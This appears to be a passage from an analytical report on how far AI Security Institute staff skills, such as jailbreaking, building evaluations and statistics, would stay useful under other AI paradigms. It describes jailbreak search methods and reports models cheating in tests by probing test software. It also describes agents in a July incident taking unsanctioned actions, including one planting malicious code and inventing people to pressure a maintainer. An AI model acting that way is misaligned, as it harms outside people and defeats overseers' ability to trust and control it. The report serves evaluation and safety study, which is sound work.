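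Of the 13 posts that aren't about a particular kind of model, eight announce partnerships, meetings or grants, or review the year. The other five cover the security of AISI's test environment, its engineering tools, good practice for AI developers, the future of human oversight, and AI-generated sexual abuse material. So AISI publishes very little about testing methods separately from the models it tests. Excluding those eight posts and one about a partnership on voice systems leaves 40, of which 34 (85 per cent) are about language models.

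Of the two posts about other kinds of model, only one reports results. It covers AISI's research on protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The safeguard worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but fine-tuning might undo it. The other post announces the partnership on voice with the company ElevenLabs. A voice system is much closer to a language model than a protein model is, because people use it by talking.

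Three more posts could move into this group. One describes a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, which covers speech as well as text. Another, on abuse material, probably concerns mainly image generators. The third asks whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which bears on whether restricting access to those tools does any good. Adding all three would bring the total to only five of 49 posts, about a tenth.

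That third post also shows the main weakness of the count, which records the system staff tested, not the skills they used. The post counts as work on language models, but a biologist could have done the hardest part, because checking whether an agent has rebuilt a biological tool correctly requires knowing how the tool should behave. The same is true of AISI's research on hacking. By the same rough sorting, about 15 of the 34 language-model posts are mainly about hacking, fraud or computer security, and much of the knowledge testers need for those is about networks and software and long predates chatbots.

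Some of AISI's statistical work is similar. One post introduces a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. AISI built it for language models, so it counts as one of the 34, but the method would apply to repeated tests of almost anything, including a robot arm.

Only one post is mainly about jailbreaking, and it describes an automated method for finding jailbreaks that work on the best-defended systems. Another examines how the wording of a question affects how likely a model is to flatter its user. The number of posts is a poor guide to how many people at AISI work on these subjects. The red team has good reason not to publish a working attack, and AISI says it shares its findings with companies, British officials and other governments. Many of the results presumably go into private reports.

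Posts also differ greatly in the amount of work they represent. A post about a large persuasion experiment, which AISI published alongside a paper in *Science*, counts the same as one about a joint statement with Germany. The share of posts about language models is therefore a poor estimate of the share of staff time spent on them, and a worse estimate of how much of what staff have learned is about them.

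The work that the blog leaves out could raise or lower language models' share of the total. It includes the red team's private reports and the reviews of developers' risk assessments that the Model Transparency team may carry out, which are mostly about language models. The biological work is also likely to be secret, since the Biological Models scientist will need Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires for regular access to top-secret material. AISI's tests of models that don't use words are in biology too, so such models probably make up a larger share of its work than of its blog, where they account for two posts in 49, or 4 per cent. Even if their true share were five times as large, language models would still account for most of the work.

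## Prompting and jailbreaking skill

Prompting and jailbreaking depend on language more directly than anything else the institutes' staff do. Someone with this skill knows how wording, context and persistence change what a model does, and can often tell whether a model that refuses a question would answer a clearer version of it. Staff use the skill to test safeguards and in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

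### Three layers

The part of this skill most specific to language models is knowing tricks that work on particular models. A tester might know that one chatbot gives fuller answers when she asks for a table, while another does better with a plain question. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of the field, says that models are "cajoled, not programmed" and that small details of a prompt can matter a great deal for no obvious reason. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) separates prompt engineering, which means tuning a prompt for one model and task, from prompt science, which looks for regularities in how models respond. Most tricks come from prompt engineering, so a tester may know that a trick works without knowing why.

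Testers also learn how safeguards fit together. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes companies training models to refuse harmful requests, running separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and trying to identify and ban malicious users. A tester who knows this can often work out which safeguard stopped a request and decide what to try next. She also knows that anyone who downloads a model can run it without the separate programs.

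The most general layer is the attacker's way of thinking. An attacker assumes that every defence has a gap, asks what its designers overlooked, looks for the easiest way through, and checks that a success wasn't luck. People who test banks' networks or look for loopholes in tax law think like this too, and most of them have never attacked a language model.

### How quickly tricks go out of date

AISI has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. In one test of biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Six months later, a test of another leading model took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack, which succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

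The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a change between model generations. AISI is more cautious in its own account, comparing two systems released six months apart without saying that one replaced the other. The comparison also covers only biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. On a single model, AISI needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests.

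Old tricks go out of date quickly on some models and slowly on others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, but that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000.

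The difference seems to come mainly from how much companies invest in defence. AISI found that models' scores on a hard science exam explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they withstood attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributed the improvement to effort and investment. If so, a jailbreak could keep working for years on a model whose developer doesn't try to stop it.

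AISI's red team has automated part of its work. In the anthrax test, the experts' algorithm got past the chatbot's safeguards only after sending thousands of automated prompts. The Star also reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, so the effort required hasn't kept rising forty-fold every six months, though the model and the subject were different. The anthrax test alone can't show how much of AISI's work is automated. If the share is large, testers need to know less about wording prompts and more about designing a search and recognising when it has succeeded.

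### Whether wording still matters

Researchers have tested prompting mostly on ordinary tasks, such as exam questions and programming. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school asked GPT-4o and its smaller version 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each for every style of prompt. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" shifted GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences almost vanished when averaged across all the questions. Formatting mattered more, since removing an instruction on how to lay out the answer lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time by about nine points.

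Both models are now old, and neither reasons at length before answering. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models that they hadn't asked to reason, five techniques, including an instruction to think step by step, raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points. On four models that did reason, no technique raised accuracy by more than about half a point, and one consistently lowered it. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nearly 13 points, far more than any prompt added for the other models.

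The American law school entrance test gave a similar result. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions with three kinds of prompt: a bare question, detailed instructions to reason like an expert tutor, and an order to reply with a single letter. The choice of prompt made no significant overall difference for any model. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent with all three, which left little room for a better prompt to help. But the two weakest models scored only 57 to 63 per cent and didn't benefit significantly either.

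Elaborate prompts can even make a model perform worse. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote strict rules for solving school mathematics problems, including a ban on outside knowledge. Compared with a simpler prompt, the rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93 to 97 per cent but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4 to 94 per cent, partly because GPT-5 took the questions too literally. The evidence is weak because Khan asked each question only once and the GPT-4o result is based on 100 problems.

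The trend varies by developer. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on programming tasks. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the number of tasks GPT-3.5 solved by about 10 per cent, but GPT-4o's by only 3 per cent. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the same examples lowered the older version's results and slightly improved the newer one's. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the systems AISI tests now.

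Prompting tricks also vary in how well they transfer between models of the same age. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the others, and accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, prompts taken from another model helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of seven others worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts cut down to the essentials usually worked on other models, although one model's prompt failed on all five others.

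*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes models reacting in extreme ways to small changes in wording that leave the meaning the same, though the studies it cites mostly date from 2024 or before. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that rewording an instruction made no significant difference to how well three newer reasoning models followed it. On balance, wording now matters less for average scores on ordinary tasks, especially for reasoning models, but it can still change the answer to a single question.

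As models improve, jailbreaking skill loses less of its value than skill at writing prompts for exams. Training doesn't work against a user who wants the right answer, and a better model needs less help to find it. A jailbreaker wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold, so she still needs her skill when the model understands her better. Her tricks stop working when the developer finds and blocks them.

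Research on software tools suggests which kinds of knowledge last longer. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 35 techniques built on language models from a leading software-engineering conference and replaced each with one automatically written prompt to a newer model. The single prompt beat between 37 and 63 per cent of the techniques, most easily where the task was to write or repair code. The techniques that lasted gave the model something it lacked, such as the results of a specialised analysis. Because of a small budget, the study used only part of the data for 20 of the 35. Still, by the same reasoning, a biologist who can give a model the right background when testing it probably has a more durable skill than a colleague who has learned its quirks.

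All these losses have happened while language models remained dominant. They reflect skills going out of date in the ordinary way, so they don't show how much expertise staff would lose if a different paradigm replaced language models.

### The layers in the four cases

If models' internals changed but people still typed requests, testers would keep most of their skill, including almost all of their ability to think like an attacker. They would have to learn which tricks work on the new design, as they already do with each new model. Refusals, checks on answers and bans on users would probably work much as they do now. Safeguards that read a model's written reasoning could disappear, which would make the staff's knowledge of how those safeguards fail useless.

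Wording tricks would be useless against a system with no text interface, such as the robot arm that takes its goal from a picture. A tester could still ask who supplies the picture, whether somebody could swap it, and what the arm does in a room unlike those it learned from. Automated search could also still work, because the thousands of variations a program tries don't need to be sentences. Some attack researchers have already moved in the opposite direction, from image classifiers to language models. They still had to recognise when an attack succeeded, which is easy when a chatbot prints a forbidden answer and harder when an arm moves slightly wrongly.

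The word "jailbreak" may have no meaning for a specialised scientific model, because a model such as ProtGPT2 has no refusals to bypass. The closest equivalents are restoring knowledge that the developer left out of the training data and getting a toxin past DNA-order screening. An experienced attacker would think of both, but she would need a biologist to carry out either test properly. Her way of thinking would help less here than with the robot arm, whose movements she could at least see.

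The result for a continual learner depends on whether it uses language. A language model that updated itself every day would make tricks stop working sooner and could make safeguards drift, so testers would have to repeat their work. The red team's experience would still help, because it covers more than prompts. AISI lists research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that a model's training data may be easier to corrupt than people had believed. That danger would grow if a model kept learning from its users. An agent that learned only from its own actions, without any text, would leave testers in much the same position as the robot arm would.

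### Whether a visible skill makes the expertise shallow

A sceptic could argue from all this that the institutes' expertise is shallow. The sceptic would be assuming that jailbreaking is the part of their work outsiders see most, that it is a collection of tricks that soon stop working, and that what outsiders see is a fair sample of what staff know. If all of that is true, a change of technology would leave the institutes with very little useful expertise.

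The premise about visibility is largely right. The New York Times article that The Star carried opens with the anthrax test, and when the government announced the trends report, it put the forty-fold figure ahead of AISI's findings on hacking and biology. A jailbreak is easy to understand and a little alarming, so it makes a better news story than a method for estimating error.

Prompting and jailbreaking tricks expire quickly, but they are only one part of the skill. A tester who finds a new jailbreak after seven hours of failed attempts is also using what she knows about safeguards and about how to search.

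The argument is weakest where it treats jailbreaking as a fair sample of the staff's knowledge. Prompting and jailbreaking are a main requirement in only two of the eight AISI adverts, so most of the expertise that AISI recruits for would remain if these skills became worthless. The adverts do understate the importance of these skills, because staff learn much of what they need on the job. Staff in Washington use them too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes joint research with AISI, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan on attacks from a public contest. But even if these skills were twice as important as the adverts suggest, their loss of value couldn't show that knowledge of statistics, networks or viruses is shallow.

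### Systems that still take instructions in words

The losses may never happen, because future systems will probably still take instructions in words. People like to say what they want, so a company selling a household robot has a reason to let customers talk to it. Customers could then also try to persuade it to do things it is meant to refuse.

AISI's recent tests fit this expectation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both general-purpose language models, broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built with no deliberate way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI gave the Astra models only an objective, and they typically took 15 to 43 hours to break in.

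The same test also suggests that skill with words could become less important even if systems still take instructions in words. The testers got these results without guiding the models, and they didn't need a jailbreak because the models ran without their safeguards. AISI said that a person steering the models might have improved the results, so a skilled prompter may still be able to help.

Prompting and jailbreaking skill is more likely to stay useful if AI systems have a language interface, but it doesn't help with systems that lack one. Even with a language interface, the skill wouldn't cover everything, since a tester who could talk a robot into misbehaving might still know nothing about how the robot balances or recognises a child.

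### Retention in each case

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements, and they exclude ordinary ageing. Testers probably spend most of their learning time on tricks, but tricks get a weight of only 40 per cent because many would soon have expired anyway. The other two layers get 30 per cent each.

| Layer | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
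|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-specific tricks | 40% | 40–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–60% |
| How safeguards are layered | 30% | 70–90% | 20–50% | 10–30% | 20–80% |
| The attacker's way of thinking | 30% | 95–100% | 50–80% | 30–60% | 50–100% |
| **Whole skill** | | **65–90%** | **20–40%** | **10–25%** | **20–80%** |

The continual learner's range is wide because it covers both a language model that updates itself, at roughly 55 to 80 per cent, and an agent that never uses text, at 20 to 40 per cent.

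The weights given to each part of the skill matter most where there is no text interface. If tricks made up 60 per cent of the skill and the attacker's way of thinking only 10 per cent, retention there would fall to between 10 and 25 per cent. A red team recruited from network security would probably do better than one recruited for skill at talking to chatbots.

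## Building and running evaluations

AISI asks applicants for evaluation experience more often than for prompting skill, and most of what AISI and the US centre publish about particular models comes from evaluations. An evaluation involves a series of different jobs, and a change of technology would affect some much more than others.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. Staff will have used a threat model to choose that danger, and they now have to turn it into abilities they can measure. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes drawing a diagram that splits a broad ability into smaller ones, then writing tests for each. AISI built 50 tasks this way to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet.

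Staff then build the tasks and the environments to run them in. In AISI's simpler hacking tests, the model looks for a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

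Engineers connect the model to this environment with software that sends the model a written brief, runs its commands and returns the results. The run ends when the model finds the flag or uses up its budget, which staff usually set as a number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

To elicit a model's capabilities, staff try different prompts, supply better tools, raise the budget and sometimes train the model further. AISI also uses expert probing, in which hacking and AI specialists work on a model together, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

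A flag makes scoring easy, because the model either found it or didn't. Open-ended answers are harder to score, and testers often use a second language model to do it. AISI did this with questions about crime, such as how to embezzle money without auditors noticing, and had the grader sort the answers into substantial, unsubstantial and refused. AISI acknowledged that these tests covered only text and only one question at a time.

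A model may find a flag on one run and miss it on the next, so staff repeat each task and calculate a success rate with a margin of error. They also read the transcripts, which record what the agent wrote and did during each run. Transcripts are dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff went through 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can lower a model's score even if it has the ability being tested. Finally, staff write up the results for officials and the developer.

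| Step | Assumptions it leans on |
|---|---|
| Choosing the ability to test | None directly |
| Building tasks and environment | Takes instructions in words (for the brief); learned from human text (for exam questions) |
| Connecting the model | Takes instructions in words; made by a few large developers |
| Elicitation | Takes instructions in words; learned from human text |
| Scoring | None if there is a flag; takes instructions in words if a grader reads the answers |
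| Statistics | Fixed after training |
| Reading transcripts | Reasoning readable as text |
| Reporting | Fixed after training; made by a few large developers |

Elicitation depends most on words, because much of it consists of choosing them. A cyber range depends on them less, because staff could replace its written brief with another kind of instruction without changing the network.

### What Inspect would need for a robot arm

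AISI's toolkit, Inspect, handles most of these steps. *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*, AISI's 2024 release announcement, lists features for prompt engineering, tool use, multi-turn dialogue and grading by another model. These features are of little use for testing a system like Meta's V-JEPA 2, which moves a robot arm towards a goal given as a picture.

To add a new model to Inspect, an engineer writes a function called "generate", which AISI says converts Inspect's messages, tools and settings into the model's own format. For the robot arm, the function would have to turn a message into a picture, and a series of movements back into a message. An engineer could probably make this work by attaching the picture to a message and writing the arm's coordinates as text. But the exchange would still resemble a conversation, while the arm adjusts its grip many times a second instead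 of taking turns.

The features for prompts would have no purpose. The features for tools would have none either, because a language model uses a tool by writing a request for it. A pressure sensor or a person with a checklist could replace the grader. AISI says Inspect also comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but testers could use hardly any of them because nearly all put their questions or tasks in words.

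The rest of the software would still help. Inspect tracks which tasks have run and what happened, and it can run untrusted code, which would include a robot's control program, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

ProtGPT2, which generates protein sequences, would be easier to connect because its input and output are both letters. An engineer could perhaps do it in a day. Scoring its output would be harder, because a language-model grader can't reliably tell a toxin from a harmless enzyme by reading the sequence.

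The engineers who built Inspect would keep their expertise if they had to rewrite the software for robots. They would build the new version faster than newcomers would, because they have learned to keep the program under test separate from the program that scores it, and to record everything in case someone later doubts a result. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the US centre running its evaluations on Inspect as well, so both institutes would need new software at the same time but could share the work.

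### Tests that don't depend on text

The Last Ones would work almost unchanged for a hacking program trained by trial and error, without any text. Staff would have to replace the written brief, perhaps with a reward for reaching the flag, but the 32 steps would stay the same. However, the range would be no use for testing a protein model or a robot, because it only tests hacking. An evaluation that doesn't depend on language will stay useful for longer only if the danger it tests for still matters.

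The skill of building secure environments applies more widely, although language affects it too. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A system that couldn't read would not have worked these things out. But it might still have escaped through a badly configured network, so staff who know how to prevent that would be just as useful.

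Experience with human baselines also carries over to other kinds of AI. AISI reports that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48 per cent on its chemistry questions and 38 per cent on its biology questions, which helps officials interpret a model's score. Staff had to recruit suitable people and give them a fair chance, as they would to compare a robot with people at stacking cups. A human baseline would be less useful for protein design, because few people could do the task without software. Testers would probably compare the new program with an older one.

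Statistics may be the most general part of all. Suppose a language model finds the flag in 12 of 40 runs. Its observed success rate, p, is 0.3, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of runs. Here the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 0.072, so the interval runs from 16 to 44 per cent. If a robot arm stacked the cups in 12 of 40 attempts, or 12 of 40 designed proteins folded as intended in a laboratory, the interval would again be 16 to 44 per cent. The formula contains only the number of attempts and the number of successes.

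Such intervals matter when a decision depends on a threshold. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer that treats a model as worrying once it gets 25 per cent of a test right, and ask whether 24.9 per cent is then harmless and 25.1 per cent risky. If a model succeeds in 12 of 40 runs, staff can't be confident that its true rate is above 25 per cent. They can be if it succeeds in 120 of 400 runs, because the interval narrows to 25.5 to 34.5 per cent.

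The formula assumes that every run is independent of the others. In practice, 40 runs may be five attempts at each of eight tasks, and a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how closely attempts at the same task agree. If ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and the 40 runs contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval then stretches from 5 to 55 per cent. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated tests, especially of agents, often vary more than the simple formula predicts. A robotics team that tried the same cup five times would have the same problem.

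### HiBayES and optstop

AISI's statistical software, HiBayES, is a more thorough way of dealing with groups of related runs. It assumes that run i succeeds with probability pᵢ, where

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ᵢ + … + βₖXₖᵢ

The left-hand side converts a probability into a number that can take any value. Each X is a feature of the run, such as which model staff were testing or how much reasoning they allowed it, and each β measures how much that feature changes the chance of success. For a robot arm, one X might be the brightness of the room.

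The software also estimates related tasks together, so that results on one affect the estimates for the others. Suppose an AI model succeeds in one of two runs at a new task but in only 10 per cent of its runs at 20 similar tasks. The raw estimate for the new task is 50 per cent, and HiBayES would move it much closer to 10 per cent. This helps when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues say that solving one task can cost hundreds of dollars, and that this type of statistical model gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points.

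HiBayES is Bayesian, so it gives probabilities for possible values of the true rate. If a tester starts with no view about the rate and then sees 12 successes in 40 independent runs, the probability that the true rate is above 25 per cent is about 80 per cent. A minister may find that easier to use than a confidence interval.

This mathematics predates AISI's work on language models. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) used the same general approach to compare classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* notes that hierarchical models are well established in the natural and social sciences but rare in AI evaluation. An AISI statistician who moved to evaluating robots could therefore draw on plenty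 of existing work.

AISI's optstop tool repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough, or until the range in which the true score probably lies stops changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool asks for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tried it on an evaluation with 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each. Across nine settings, it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the 2,000 planned runs and led to the same overall conclusions. The savings would be smaller for an evaluation with fewer planned repeats.

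The program accepts pass-or-fail results, marks out of ten and continuous scores, such as how far a robot arm lands from its target. Stopping rules are also much older than AI. The statistician Abraham Wald worked them out during the Second World War, partly so that military supplies would need less testing.

Some statistical work is specific to language models. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a way to correct for the mistakes that language-model graders make. But these corrections concern the grader, so they would remain useful for testing any kind of system, as long as testers used language models to grade the results.

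### What went wrong in 2026

AISI's evaluations had three problems in 2026, and its staff learned something about testing from each. One was that they had been stopping tests too early. According to AISI, a larger token budget used to make little difference because agents got stuck. A modest limit therefore seemed harmless, but it affected the results of newer models. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrower hacking tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

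AISI now tests models at several token budgets and checks whether the score is still rising at the largest. The same approach applies to protein models, with the budget counted in generated sequences instead of tokens. Suppose one in every 10,000 sequences a model generates is dangerous. Testers who generate 100 sequences have about a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous one, while those who generate 30,000 have a 95 per cent chance. The smaller test would make the model look safe, even if the testers could recognise every toxin.

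Models also cheated in evaluations, which AISI defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal, whether or not the model means to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model staff checked had tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. In one task that staff had made impossible by mistake, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. The simple formula gives GPT-5.4 a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 17 per cent, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

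AI systems that don't use language can also cheat. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. A tester who has seen language models cheat would know to check the grasp from another camera angle.

Methods of detecting cheating are more specific to language models. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has a language model scan the transcripts and people check them by hand. The US centre has three models review each transcript against a list of known tricks and averages their confidence. For a robot, staff would need to search video and sensor readings instead.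 But they have already learned not to rely on what a system says about itself, so they would lose less of their expertise than if self-reports had worked.

The most serious trouble came in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which staff tested seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

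A confidence interval for 10 runs in 122 would mean little, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, and in some runs a faulty brief led them to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. They also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. AISI has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and test designs that assume a capable model may exceed its instructions. Anthropic found four incidents with a related cause in tests that an outside partner had built for its models. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them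 to the real internet.

Most of these lessons would apply to a robot. Its testers would need somebody watching, and a fence and an emergency stop that worked whatever the robot did. The incident also suggests telling the agent explicitly not to deceive people, but the testers couldn't do that with a robot. The lessons matter less for a protein model, because it takes no actions and its output is harmless until someone makes the molecule. Staff would need to worry about who could see the results.

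### Testing a system that keeps learning

With a continual learner, a result could be out of date before the test finishes. Suppose a model learns from each attempt, and its success rate rises steadily from 10 to 30 per cent over 200 runs. The average is 20 per cent, and the simple formula gives an interval of about 14 to 26 per cent, but by the end of the test the model's real rate is 30 per cent. A stopping rule could make this worse by ending the test before the improvement became obvious.

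Testers could avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the model before each run, if the developer let them. This would give them a good measurement, but of a system that nobody would be using a month later. Customers' copies would diverge after release, so staff would have to test a sample of them, as factory inspectors do. If they tested 60 copies at random and found none that could break into a network, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of all copies could do so. If 2,000 copies were in use, nearly 100 could still have that ability.

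Some of AISI's existing methods would help. Luettgau and colleagues say their software can be used to compare tests run at different times. Staff could also adapt the idea of plotting performance against budget by giving a saved copy more and more practice at hacking and measuring how quickly it improved. The results would give officials some idea of what the copies might become. But staff would need new tasks much more often, because a system that learned from its tests might remember the answers, and they would need access to copies held by many organisations. Medicines regulators, who keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug, probably know more about this kind of work than AI testers do.

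### Software and judgement

Much of the work of building and running evaluations looks like ordinary software engineering. AISI's Engineering Playbook divides the infrastructure for evaluations into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale, and a good software engineer from a bank could probably build most of it. If evaluation were only software engineering, nearly all of the expertise would still be useful if another kind of AI replaced language models. It would also be easy to replace, especially as AI agents take over more programming.

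The problems of 2026 count against this view. The faulty briefs were engineering mistakes, and more careful checking might have caught them. But a program that stopped runs at 2.5 million tokens worked as its developers intended. They were wrong about how models would use a larger budget, and debugging would not have revealed this. Nobody knows the correct score for a new model, so an engineer can't check an evaluation the way they would check a payroll program against the correct wages.

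Experienced evaluators might say that the software is the easy part, and that the valuable skill is knowing when a low score understates a system's ability. An agent that gives up after three commands, or keeps calling a tool that returns errors, has probably not shown what it can do. People who have read hundreds of transcripts notice this quickly. They would not have the same instinct for a robot arm, where a roboticist would first consider whether someone had knocked the camera.

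This argument is mostly right, and it gives good reason to expect expertise in elicitation to lose more value than expertise in any other part of the work. But procedures now replace some of the judgement. Staff can plot a score against the budget to see whether a test ended too early, and a newcomer can read the graph. Ududec's *Beyond Pass/Fail* describes how AISI uses transcripts to find faults in tasks that could lead staff to misjudge a model's ability, and the same search would make sense with a robot's records. The judgement also goes out of date even while language models remain dominant. After two years of testing little else, AISI's experts underestimated the effect of a larger budget.

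### Retention in each case

The ranges below are judgements and exclude ordinary ageing. Elicitation has the largest weight, 30 per cent, because staff learn most of it on the job. If its weight were 50 per cent, both ends of the range for a system with no text interface would fall by about seven points.

| Part of the work | Weight | Changed internals | No text interface | Specialised scientific model | Continual learner |
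|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task design and baselines | 20% | 95–100% | 50–70% | 40–60% | 50–90% |
| Environments and test software | 20% | 95–100% | 40–70% | 40–60% | 50–90% |
| Elicitation | 30% | 70–90% | 15–35% | 15–35% | 15–70% |
| Scoring and transcripts | 15% | 60–95% | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–80% |
| Statistics and reporting | 15% | 95–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 70–90% |
| **Whole skill** | | **80–95%** | **40–60%** | **35–55%** | **40–80%** |

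If models' internals changed, expertise in scoring and transcripts would suffer most, because models might stop writing out their reasoning. Expertise in statistics would become much less useful only with a continual learner, because the usual methods assume that the system stays the same between runs. The lower estimates for the continual learner describe an agent that never uses text. With a language model that updated itself, staff would probably keep 65 to 80 per cent of their expertise.

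## General machine-learning knowledge

Some of what AISI's staff know would be familiar to anyone who trains neural networks, whether for chatbots, cameras or weather forecasts. This general knowledge covers how a system learns from data, why it may fail on new examples, and how to run a fair experiment. Six of the eight AISI adverts list it as a main requirement, the same number as for evaluations, so any overall estimate depends a good deal on how durable this knowledge is.

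### Five parts

Optimisation means adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, and generalisation is how well the result works on examples that the network hasn't seen. Nearly all neural networks learn by repeating one small step:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient measures how much the error would grow if the weight rose slightly, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Researchers were already training networks this way in the 1980s.

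Experimental method includes choosing a fair baseline, changing one thing at a time and keeping test examples out of the training data. Staff who understand large-scale training and compute can split a model across many chips, keep a run stable for weeks and estimate its cost. Interpretability means working out what a network does from its internal numbers instead of its answers. Staff also use rules of thumb, such as scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, parameters or computing power.

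The table shows where staff could have learned each part. "Through them" means the knowledge is general, but most people now learn it while working on language models. The entries are judgements.

| Part | Known before language models | Learned through them | True only of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and generalisation | The learning step, overfitting | Settings that keep very large networks stable | Very little |
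| Experimental method | Baselines, controls, separate test data | Checking whether test questions have leaked into training data | Quirks of particular text benchmarks |
| Large-scale training and compute | Training on a few chips | Training on hundreds or thousands | Running long conversations cheaply |
| Interpretability | Probes, studies of image classifiers | Sparse autoencoders on large networks | Naming a feature from the sentences that trigger it |
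| Rules of thumb | Error falls predictably with more data | Balancing model size against data | The exact numbers in the formulas |

### One safeguard in two kinds of model

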